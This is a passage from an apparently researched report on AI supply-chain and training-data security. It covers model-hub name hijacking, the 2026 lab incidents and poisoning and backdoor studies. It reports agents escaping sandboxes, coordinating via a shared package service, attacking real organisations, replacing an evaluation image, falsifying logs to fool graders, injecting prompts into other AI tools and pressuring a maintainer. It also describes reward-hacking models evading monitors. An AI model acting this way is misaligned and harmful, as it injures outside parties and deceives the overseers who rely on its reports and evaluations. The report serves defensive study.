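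Saraf and Balassiano, who work at Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both services offered models whose authors' names were no longer registered on Hugging Face. The researchers registered some of these names, uploaded models containing a backdoor and deployed them. The backdoors gave them access to the machines running the models on Microsoft's service and to a container with limited access on Google's. They removed the backdoors afterwards and did not alter anyone else's files. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could claim.

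Google now checks every day for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. Saraf and Balassiano warned in September 2025 that the underlying problem remained for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

### Formats, pinned versions and signatures

The simplest defence against dangerous pickle files is to refuse them. Many labs can do this for new models, but some older and specialised ones may exist only as pickle files. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, has a restricted mode that allows only approved functions in a pickle file. *PickleBall* (2025) found that in 15% of repositories with only pickle models, at least one model wouldn't load in this mode. Researchers who need such a model will be tempted to turn the protection off. A safer option is to load the model on an isolated machine that holds no keys and convert it to safetensors.

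The safety of a file format also depends on the software that opens it. In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library that let a model's configuration file run an attacker's code even with trust_remote_code turned off (SiliconANGLE, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model*, 2026). The next month, Mascellino reported three flaws with a similar effect in Diffusers, the company's library for image-generating models (*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, 2026). Labs that had followed the standard advice were still exposed until they updated.

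Developers can pin a model to one version, as marketplaces do with plugins, to protect against later changes. If an attacker takes over an abandoned name and uploads something else, the pinned version won't exist there and the download will fail. But the pinned version may itself be unsafe. Someone who pinned a Mir2k model on its first day would have avoided the malicious template but still received the hidden program. Saraf and Balassiano recommend that organisations with sensitive systems also scan a model, copy it to storage they control and load it only from there.

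A signature adds proof of who published the files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool computes a fingerprint for each file in a model's folder and signs the list of fingerprints. A user can recompute the fingerprints and check that the signature belongs to the expected publisher. The check fails if someone has altered a file after signing. The same method works for a folder of training data.

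Signatures would help most against stolen tokens and reused names, because an attacker could replace the files but couldn't sign them as the original publisher. But users have to know which publisher to expect and reject files without a valid signature. A signature also proves only where a file came from. The owner of Mir2k could have signed both models, and a careless publisher can sign a dataset that already contains poisoned examples. A signature wouldn't help either if attackers took over the publisher's release system, as they did with TanStack.

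### Agents that choose their own downloads

Researchers have usually heard of a model or looked at its page before they download it. An agent may search for a model that fits its task, then download and load the first plausible result within a minute, before anyone has examined it.

There is some public evidence that agents choose their own downloads. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank and colleagues gave coding agents a small language model, one graphics processor, ten hours and web access, and asked them to improve the model's score on a test. The agents had to find or make their own training data. Some instead broke the rules by downloading a model that another developer had already trained to follow instructions. The study wasn't about security, and the agents worked in a test environment. But the task is close to what labs want research agents to do, and the agents selected outside material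 without asking anyone. There is no public data on how often this happens on labs' own systems.

Warnings designed for people may not reach an agent. Protect AI noted in its early research that Hugging Face showed warnings on its website but not to programs downloading the same model or dataset. A lab can deal with this by making its agents download from an internal mirror that holds only checked files. The mirror can also reject files that no scanner could read, even if they are labeled "Safe".

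Such a mirror is less useful if agents can still reach the public hub directly. The models ARTEX published sent stolen keys to a Hugging Face repository, and one of the attacks Novee demonstrated on Claude Code did much the same. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. This would block that way of stealing data, but it wouldn't stop a malicious model from altering files inside the lab. To prevent that, the lab also has to deny the machine that first opens a download access to its training data and checkpoints.

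## Incident reports from AI labs in 2026

The labs' own incident reports describe their research systems in more detail than outsiders had seen before. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported cases of agents attacking real organisations. Most of the agents were being tested on their hacking ability at the time.

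None of the three reported that an outsider had planted text for these agents. The agents overstepped while trying to complete their tasks, so the cases are mainly evidence of what an agent can reach inside a lab and how long people take to notice.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could find and exploit software flaws. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report that August, agents got past their isolation on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13 in an attempt to pass the test. The research model did most of this.

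The agents read some of Hugging Face's private data and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent also edited a private repository and proposed merging the edit, but the edit never reached Hugging Face's products. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16 before the company knew who the intruder was, reports that its published packages and container images were also clean. According to OpenAI, the agents did write to some repositories on the hub, so Hugging Face presumably means that they didn't alter models or datasets that other people rely on.

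The agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems, and that part of the company's account has more to do with training.

### One credential for many workloads

OpenAI's research environment gave each training or evaluation run its own container, an isolated computing space. Many containers couldn't reach the public internet directly, so agents installed software through an internal package service. The attacks on LiteLLM, Axios and TanStack show why a lab would want such a service.

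But OpenAI gave many of the runs the same credential for it, which let agents leave files there as well as download software. Runs that the company meant to keep apart could therefore exchange text there.

The first message came from an agent in a training run, not a hacking test. On May 12 the agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents began to find notes like this one and add their own, which they could do without exploiting any flaw.

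OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs on July 5 and 6 and rebuilt the service. By July 8 agents had found another way to leave messages on it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report that the agents needed only the minimal permissions required to install packages (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). As they understand it, the service's makers did not intend to keep users' activity separate.

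Removing the shared credential was sensible but couldn't have been enough, because any service that sandboxes share connects them if one sandbox can read traces of another's activity there. Cline's shared cache had connected two jobs in the same way.

An agent may therefore be able to change more than its own permissions list shows, which is the third of the five links. On July 19 agents in OpenAI's research environment gained administrator control of a computing cluster. They also obtained tokens linked to a service that stores passwords and keys, and to the environment's automated build system. OpenAI reports no changes to checkpoints or training datasets, but doesn't say whether this access would have allowed them. An ordinary coding agent would be much less likely to get that far, because these models were unusually good at hacking and OpenAI had asked them to hack.

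### Messages that drew agents away from their tasks

OpenAI invited Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies the risks of misaligned AI, to examine how the agents behaved. They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service between July 8 and 13. On finding the service, one agent reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 50 were taking part within hours of the first message.

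Many participants had a task they couldn't solve honestly. OpenAI says 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been answered correctly by any model. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were more likely to join the discussion the longer OpenAI let them work.

Agents took direction from one another. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents' records, Wijk and colleagues found that nine agents had received assignments from this agent, directly or through others. OpenAI counts messages from other agents among the causes of the incident because they led models to deviate from their goal.

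This is evidence on the second link, because text that no user or developer had written, in a place intended for software packages, changed what hundreds of agents did. It doesn't provide even a rough attack success rate, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and the published accounts don't make clear how many saw the board and ignored it.

The agents also had good reason to follow the messages, which offered help with the benchmark they were all trying to pass. In Tenet's demonstration, following the false error reports was likewise close to what the agents were already trying to do. A stranger's instruction to weaken a data filter would not fit an agent's task in this way unless the stranger could make it look like part of the job.

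The habit probably came partly from training. OpenAI found that some of its training environments had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, which likely made the message board more obvious to them later.

### A replaced evaluation image

From July 9, an agent also tampered with an evaluation by replacing a trusted container image in the package service's cache with its own version. The image, part of the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym, contained software that agents were supposed to attack. The agent was trying to control its target so that it could complete its task. If one of OpenAI's systems had requested the trusted image, it could have received the agent's version under the trusted name and run it automatically.

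OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any workload had pulled or run the image, although agents had tried to make this happen. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the outside review, describes what appears to be the same effort. Agents put altered targets in a cache and tried to get them loaded, and some risked failing their own tasks to do so.

No other public incident comes as close to what an outside attacker might want. An agent changed part of an evaluation at a leading lab, nobody reviewed the change, and it took effect in the cache. The image never ran, but OpenAI doesn't credit a safeguard for that. If it had run, the model might have passed a task it couldn't solve, and the lab would have overestimated its ability. Someone who wanted a dangerous model released would instead try to make the lab underestimate its ability.

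Pinning the image to its cryptographic hash would probably have prevented this, as long as agents couldn't edit the hash and the software checked the image against it, a check that was missing in Plugin4Shell.

OpenAI also found that agents tried to erase or alter outputs and message logs, mostly to convince an automated grader that they hadn't cheated. It says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Yet Wijk and colleagues found false tool results, all small-scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means that agents could make a log record something misleading but couldn't change it afterward. An investigator would depend on these records to determine whether an agent had obeyed planted text.

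### Alerts that didn't stop the runs

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 26 agents took administrator control of the package service, and on June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

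Heavy traffic from the agents knocked the service out late on July 4. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had found. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents had internet access again on July 8. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand what the message board was or why it mattered.

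Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a monitoring tool raised a third alert, about unusual activity by accounts connected with the package service. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be the intruder, told Hugging Face and began to contain the agents. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

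The first automated alert came within a day of the June compromise, but containment took another 23 days. The people who received the alert judged it tolerable, so better sensors alone would not have prevented the delay. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and estimates that the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Like the recorded attacks on software packages, this activity was easy to notice because the agents scanned the network, crashed a shared service and posted thousands of messages a day.

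### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the tests. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left Claude with access.

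In the incident closest to the attacks on software suppliers, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data, because the company shared its name with the fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

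These tests ran on separate machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, so they reveal little about what an agent could do to a training run. They do show how long such activity can go unnoticed. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't find them until July 24, and the two organisations it had reached by the end of the month hadn't noticed anything either.

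Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed the relevant transcripts. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from training environments, and found nothing else as severe. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, so the result depends partly on how well Claude recognises its own misconduct.

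Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had said the incidents were closer to operational failures because Claude believed it was in a simulation. By September, the company thought Claude had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue. When researchers replayed the PyPI run with stronger hints that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

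One of Anthropic's follow-up tests is relevant to review, the fourth link. It checked whether the company's newer monitors, which read an agent's reasoning after the fact, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the PyPI case, because Claude's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which doesn't see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents. An agent's justification can evidently mislead an automated reviewer that reads it, even when the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

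Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives one reason for the slow detection. The company's large effort to harden its systems that spring missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". For most of them, Anthropic reviewed only a sample of transcripts, and only after the evaluations had run.

Anthropic's October disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers more than hacking tests. It describes four kinds of behaviour, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages. The last kind matters most for planted text, because a lab may rely on such limits to control what its agents read,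 and an agent that gets around them could reach pages the lab meant to exclude. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

AISI also had an incident in the last week of July. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving the agents internet access and turning off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

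In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. This is one of the few recorded tests of the fourth link with a real reviewer. AISI is cautious about the result because in several cases the outcome depended on someone's vigilance and not on a technical barrier. An engineer at a lab who reviews a change from the team's own agent also has less reason to be wary than this maintainer, who was dealing with strangers.

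The same agent attempted prompt injection against other people's AI coding tools. It tried to plant instructions where it expected the tools to read and run them. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

Another part of the incident resembles what happened at OpenAI, except that the text was on the public web. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind. Agents in later runs found and used these, although AISI had meant each run to be separate. The messages helped the later agents, but anyone can post on GitHub, and it isn't clear that those agents had a reliable way to check who had written the messages.

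Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such behaviour in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five. AISI thinks the difficulty of the task contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond what the testers intended. But agents overstepped in other runs where they had all the information they needed.

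### Instructions in a model's own summary

An agent's writing can also influence its own later work. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, the software running a long task often has the model summarise its progress, then continue from the summary instead of the full record. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that a model had added instructions to its own summary.

Such an addition is hard to correct during the task because, once the summary has replaced the record, the model may no longer see the user's original request, and an instruction it made up can look like one from the user. The models in the Hugging Face incident had sometimes abused the same summarising process when trying to hide cheating from a grader.

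The model wrote these instructions itself, so the September case isn't an attack, but it suggests how an agent could come to treat planted text as authoritative. If the model copied a sentence from a web page into a summary, the markers showing where it came from could disappear, and the sentence would read like part of the agent's own plan. Chu's survey raises a similar concern about long-term memory.

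### What carries over to an outsider's attack

An outsider's prompt injection differs from these cases because the outsider doesn't share the agent's goal. On OpenAI's message board and in AISI's tests, agents followed other agents working towards the same goal. In Anthropic's hacking tests, Claude pursued the goal in its prompt too far. An outsider who wanted to alter a training run would have to turn an agent away from its task, or at least mislead it about the task.

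The models were also tested under unusual conditions, with instructions to hack, fewer safeguards than released products and, in many runs, a task with no legitimate solution. OpenAI later found that its production software and system prompt could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. With those protections, an agent that maintains data scripts should behave far better than the ones in the incident. But OpenAI acknowledges that research workloads, including those used in training and evaluation, often lack them.

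Still, agents treated unverified text as worth acting on, and a model that receives everything in one stream cannot reliably tell another agent's note from an outsider's imitation. OpenAI seems to recognize this risk, since it plans to train its models to resist manipulation through unverified channels between agents.

The findings about infrastructure apply more directly to attacks by outsiders. An altered image has the same effect whether the agent overstepped on its own or followed an outsider's instructions. In both cases, a shared service connects two sandboxes and the same staff respond to the alerts.

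### How long detection took

| Incident | Began | Noticed by the organisation running the agents | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take control of OpenAI's package service | June 26 | June 27, but the run continued | 1 day |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks real systems | January | August | About 7 months |
| Earliest of Anthropic's other three incidents | April | July 24 | About 3 months |
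| Agents in AISI's tests target real people | July 25 | July 28 | 3 days |

An overnight data-cleaning script would have delivered its output before anyone noticed most of these incidents. The lab might still have caught the problem before releasing a model, since releases usually come much later.

AISI's security team saw unusual data transfers on the morning of July 28, and within about an hour the institute had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The alert came from general network monitoring, not from monitoring of the agents themselves, so an agent that made a harmful change to a file inside the network would not have triggered it.

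A lab might notice an agent interfering with its training code sooner than these delays suggest. Anthropic was already monitoring its internal coding agents more closely than its evaluations. But the table contains only incidents that somebody eventually found. Anthropic found its cases in a search prompted by OpenAI's announcement, which followed a break-in that the victim had already made public.

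### Accounts written by the organisations at fault

Nearly all of this information comes from the organisations whose agents caused the incidents. They have logs that nobody else can access, but they also have an interest in how the incidents are portrayed. OpenAI's report is unusually detailed, with events timed to the minute, and it includes facts that a company concerned only with its image would have left out, such as the decision on June 27 to let the run continue. Its explanation of the causes is less convincing. OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events, but its own analysis shows that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the training runs behind the research model.

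Wijk and colleagues partly checked OpenAI's account during six days at the company, using about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board. They agree with OpenAI that agents in separate sandboxes coordinated a large attack and knew it was outside their assigned tasks, but they disagree about the motive. OpenAI describes agents that wanted to find the solutions online, whereas the reviewers think most wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. If the reviewers are right, the main target was the evaluation itself, and Hugging Face was a place to look for clues about it.

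OpenAI set the scope of the review, which excluded the earlier events in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. The reviewers could confirm that messages steered agents, and they saw the attempts to replace evaluation targets. They did not assess why OpenAI's staff responded to the alerts as they did, and the public has only OpenAI's account of that.

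OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review, though the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They stand by their findings but admit they kept in mind that a harsh review might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

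Within six weeks of its first account, Anthropic had added an incident, found a gap in its search and retracted its main claim about what Claude believed. It has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the four incidents.

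## Experiments and cases that show what tampering does to a model

None of the organisations in the previous section reported that anyone had altered a model. Researchers study the effects of tampering by poisoning their own models, most of them far smaller than the ones labs release. The rest of the evidence comes from accidents inside labs and one confirmed case of an insider who interfered with training.

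### A constant number of poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training text. Researchers used to describe data poisoning this way, which implied that larger models should be safer. If an attacker needs 0.1% of the text, for example, a larger dataset would require more than most outsiders could plant. The paper's experiments were the largest of their kind at the time. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

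The researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another name for weights). Each model read about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computing. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. They also trained the two smaller models on half as much text and on twice as much, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

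The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training text was

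(250 × 1,680) / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

For the 600-million-parameter model, the same documents made up 0.0035%.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage in which a model is trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to stop refusing these requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

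This is good evidence that a lab can't rely on the size of its dataset to dilute poison, but much weaker evidence that 250 documents would seriously harm a frontier model. Gibberish is only a nuisance, and a model may need more examples to learn behavior more useful to an attacker. The team also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a product. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as researchers continued training on clean text.

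### Getting into the data and surviving later training

An outsider doesn't need a lab's agent to attempt this kind of poisoning, because labs collect much of their text from the public web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a training dataset. They simulated the process instead of posting anything, and multiplied three probabilities:

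- 3.4% of the pages they sampled had a comment section.
- 71.9% of comments survived the step that extracts plain text from a page.
- 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove low-quality text.

The product is about 0.13%. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the dataset would require trying roughly 190,000 pages. The estimate is based on published filters, and a leading lab's private filters may be stricter or looser.

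This calculation helps explain why write access matters so much. If an agent added text to a dataset after filtering, the text would bypass all three steps, and the lab would have to rely on permissions and review to stop it.

Graf and colleagues also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one of two rival companies or products, then fine-tuned them on clean data. About 40% of the bias remained in the smallest model, but less than 15% in the two largest. Larger models might therefore lose the effects of poisoned data more easily.

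In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent through fine-tuning, preference training (in which the model learns which of two answers people prefer) and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

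One kind of trigger could occur naturally in a user's own request. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries:

| Model size (parameters) | Trigger in the user's own request | Trigger placed by an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
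| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A prompt counts as a success if any of 32 tries succeeds, which gives higher figures than a single try would. This is reasonable for an agent that meets the same trigger many times, but the 92.7% for the 4-billion-parameter agent is the share of prompts that worked at least once, not the share of tries in which the agent obeyed.

The clean training hardly weakened the backdoor. For the largest model and the natural trigger, the rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end of training. The poisoning didn't show up on standard benchmarks either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

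However, the 0.1% was a large amount of poison, about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500, the largest agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts containing the attacker's trigger. That figure comes from a single training run, and the rate was only 0.8% in another run with 20 times as much poison, so the exact rates at these low levels mean little. Without the trigger, the rate was zero. A few thousand documents can apparently make a finished agent behave harmfully on occasion, but far less reliably than 250 documents made models produce gibberish.

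The two studies disagree about the effect of model size, and they differ in too many ways to settle the question. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference, which ordinary fine-tuning may weaken, while Hu and colleagues tied a specific command to a specific trigger. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but that is a long extrapolation from a model with 4 billion parameters. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how poison fares in the extra stage of training on high-quality data that many labs now add after pretraining.

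### Poison in the later stages

The datasets for later training stages are much smaller, so an agent or a supplier that can edit them needs to change very little. In experiments for *PoisonForge* (2026), only 10 poisoned fine-tuning examples could teach models to include an attacker's choice of names, years or places in their answers. The models did more than copy the years, producing 39 different ones on average when the examples contained only seven. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning, about 200 poisoned samples were enough to plant a backdoor that undermined a model's safety training, regardless of the dataset's size.

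Whether such a backdoor lasts depends on the model's later training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning of four models so that they would comply with harmful requests after a trigger phrase. Poisoning about 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made the attack work more than 90% of the time. Preference training on clean data then cut the success rate to nearly zero.

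When the researchers also poisoned the preference data, the attack succeeded nearly every time. They used about 22 poisoned fine-tuning examples and altered at most 1% of the preference pairs. In a second version of the pipeline, poisoning either stage alone had little effect, but poisoning both worked. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training had switched the backdoor off without removing it. A lab that tests each stage separately could underestimate the danger, particularly if one agent or storage account can access the data for several stages.

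Preference training nearly eliminated this backdoor but left the one in Hu and colleagues' agents intact, even though both teams drew on the same public collection of preferences. This is probably because the collection is about harmful requests. Training on it directly discourages the behaviour that Sanderson and colleagues planted, but it contains little that would discourage an agent from running a particular command. If so, safety training is a partial defence that works best against the misbehaviour it was designed for.

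Screening data before training does not always remove poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that none of 11 ways of screening fine-tuning data reliably removed their poison. Its effect depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned, whereas in Souly and colleagues' work the effect depended on the number of poisoned examples.

### Removing a backdoor

A lab that discovers a backdoor can retrain from a clean checkpoint or try to repair the model. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes a repair that needs no further training. The method compares the model's internal activity with and without the backdoor's trigger, and averages the difference to find a direction associated with the backdoor. It then edits the weights so that the layers' outputs have no component in that direction.

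In the simple version, deleting the backdoor direction also made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, because that direction overlapped with those the model uses to refuse them. Kim and colleagues therefore preserve four refusal directions while removing the backdoor. Their method had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences they compared, including 0% for backdoors that inserted code, and it changed the models' ordinary behaviour very little.

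But the method works only once someone has identified the trigger, so a lab that doesn't know it has been attacked has nothing to compare. A lab investigating a known incident might recover the trigger from the altered files, if it still has them.

### Faulty training environments at Anthropic

Readers have to judge how far results from a small poisoned model apply to a frontier one. Anthropic's account of its own mistakes avoids that problem, because the mistakes happened in the pipeline that produced its released models. But they were accidents, and nobody was trying to hide them.

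By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. Automated reviewers flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and the cases piled up. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after fixing them. The problems ranged from broken tasks to reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task.

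Anthropic had also been training on its models' private reasoning by mistake. A model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and researchers read this text for signs of bad intentions. Anthropic tries to keep the text away from the code that assigns rewards, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing. *Alignment Risk Update* (Anthropic, April 7, 2026) reports that an error exposed the reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved operating a computer screen, office work and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

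Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed the models. The same uncertainty would be just as much of a problem after an attack, because a lab can find and fix the faulty code in a day and still not know what the model learned from it.

These faults bear on the last two of the five links. They got past whatever review existed and took effect in real training runs, and at least one lasted through several models. They don't show that an outsider's change would last as long. An attacker who understood the pipeline could make a change that was harder to notice than an accident, but most outsiders would know little about the pipeline and might well break something engineers would notice. Anthropic writes in the April document that it has defences against data poisoning but can't definitively rule it out.

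### A model trained on 80 flawed environments

To see what such faults could do if nobody fixed them, Anthropic trained a model about the size of Claude Opus on 80 of its real environments that it knew were open to cheating. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) call this model Hacker-Opus in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*.

Hacker-Opus learned to cheat on the tasks, as expected, but it also behaved worse in situations it had not trained on. In simulations where another model played the part of the computer systems, Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The starting model never carried out an unauthorised attack in the same simulations, which is strong evidence that training in the flawed environments caused the attacks.

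Qi and colleagues found no sign that Hacker-Opus had a goal of preserving itself or sabotaging research. When a test had no obvious grader, the model looked well behaved. It seems to have learned to pursue a high score by almost any means. That is narrower than a general tendency to do harm, but the model could still harm a system that stood between it and a high score.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a milder result. Researchers trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding environments that they could cheat. Both learned to cheat and also cheated in unfamiliar environments, but they showed almost no bad behaviour where there was no reward to seek. Hacker-Opus also behaved well in that situation, so the results differ mainly in how far the models would go when a reward was available. That difference could come from the model,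 the environments or the tests.

Cheating can also pass from one model to another. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that when a capable model had learned to exploit flawed environments, other models fine-tuned on its output could pick up the same habits, although in several cases the habits were less persistent than in models that had learned them through reinforcement learning. Labs do train new models on text from old ones. According to Anthropic's April document, Mythos Preview learned early on from records of previous Claude models. A fault could therefore persist in later models even after the lab repaired the environment.

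The Hacker-Opus result shows that errors in scoring rules can turn a frontier-sized model towards serious misbehaviour without anyone writing a malicious example. But Anthropic picked all 80 environments because they were flawed, whereas a successful attacker might change one or two among a great many sound ones. The experiment doesn't show how few flawed environments would be enough.

### Going back three days

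In February 2026, while Mythos Preview was still in training, Anthropic found that the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, and changed the environments so that it wouldn't learn them again.

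This case shows what a lab needs to recover. Someone had to notice the behaviour, and Anthropic needed a checkpoint old enough to be clean and had to understand the cause well enough to avoid repeating it. With all three, Anthropic lost three days of training and had to repair the environments.

Recovery from tampering would be harder at each point. Mythos Preview's odd notes appeared in ordinary tasks, whereas a backdoor would stay hidden until someone used the trigger. The lab would also have to work out when the tampering began. In the incidents described earlier, some organisations took months to discover what their agents had done. A lab that learned of a bad dataset that late might have no suitable checkpoint left, or might already have released the model. If an attacker had altered the saved checkpoints themselves, the lab would need fingerprints recorded beforehand to know which ones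 it could trust.

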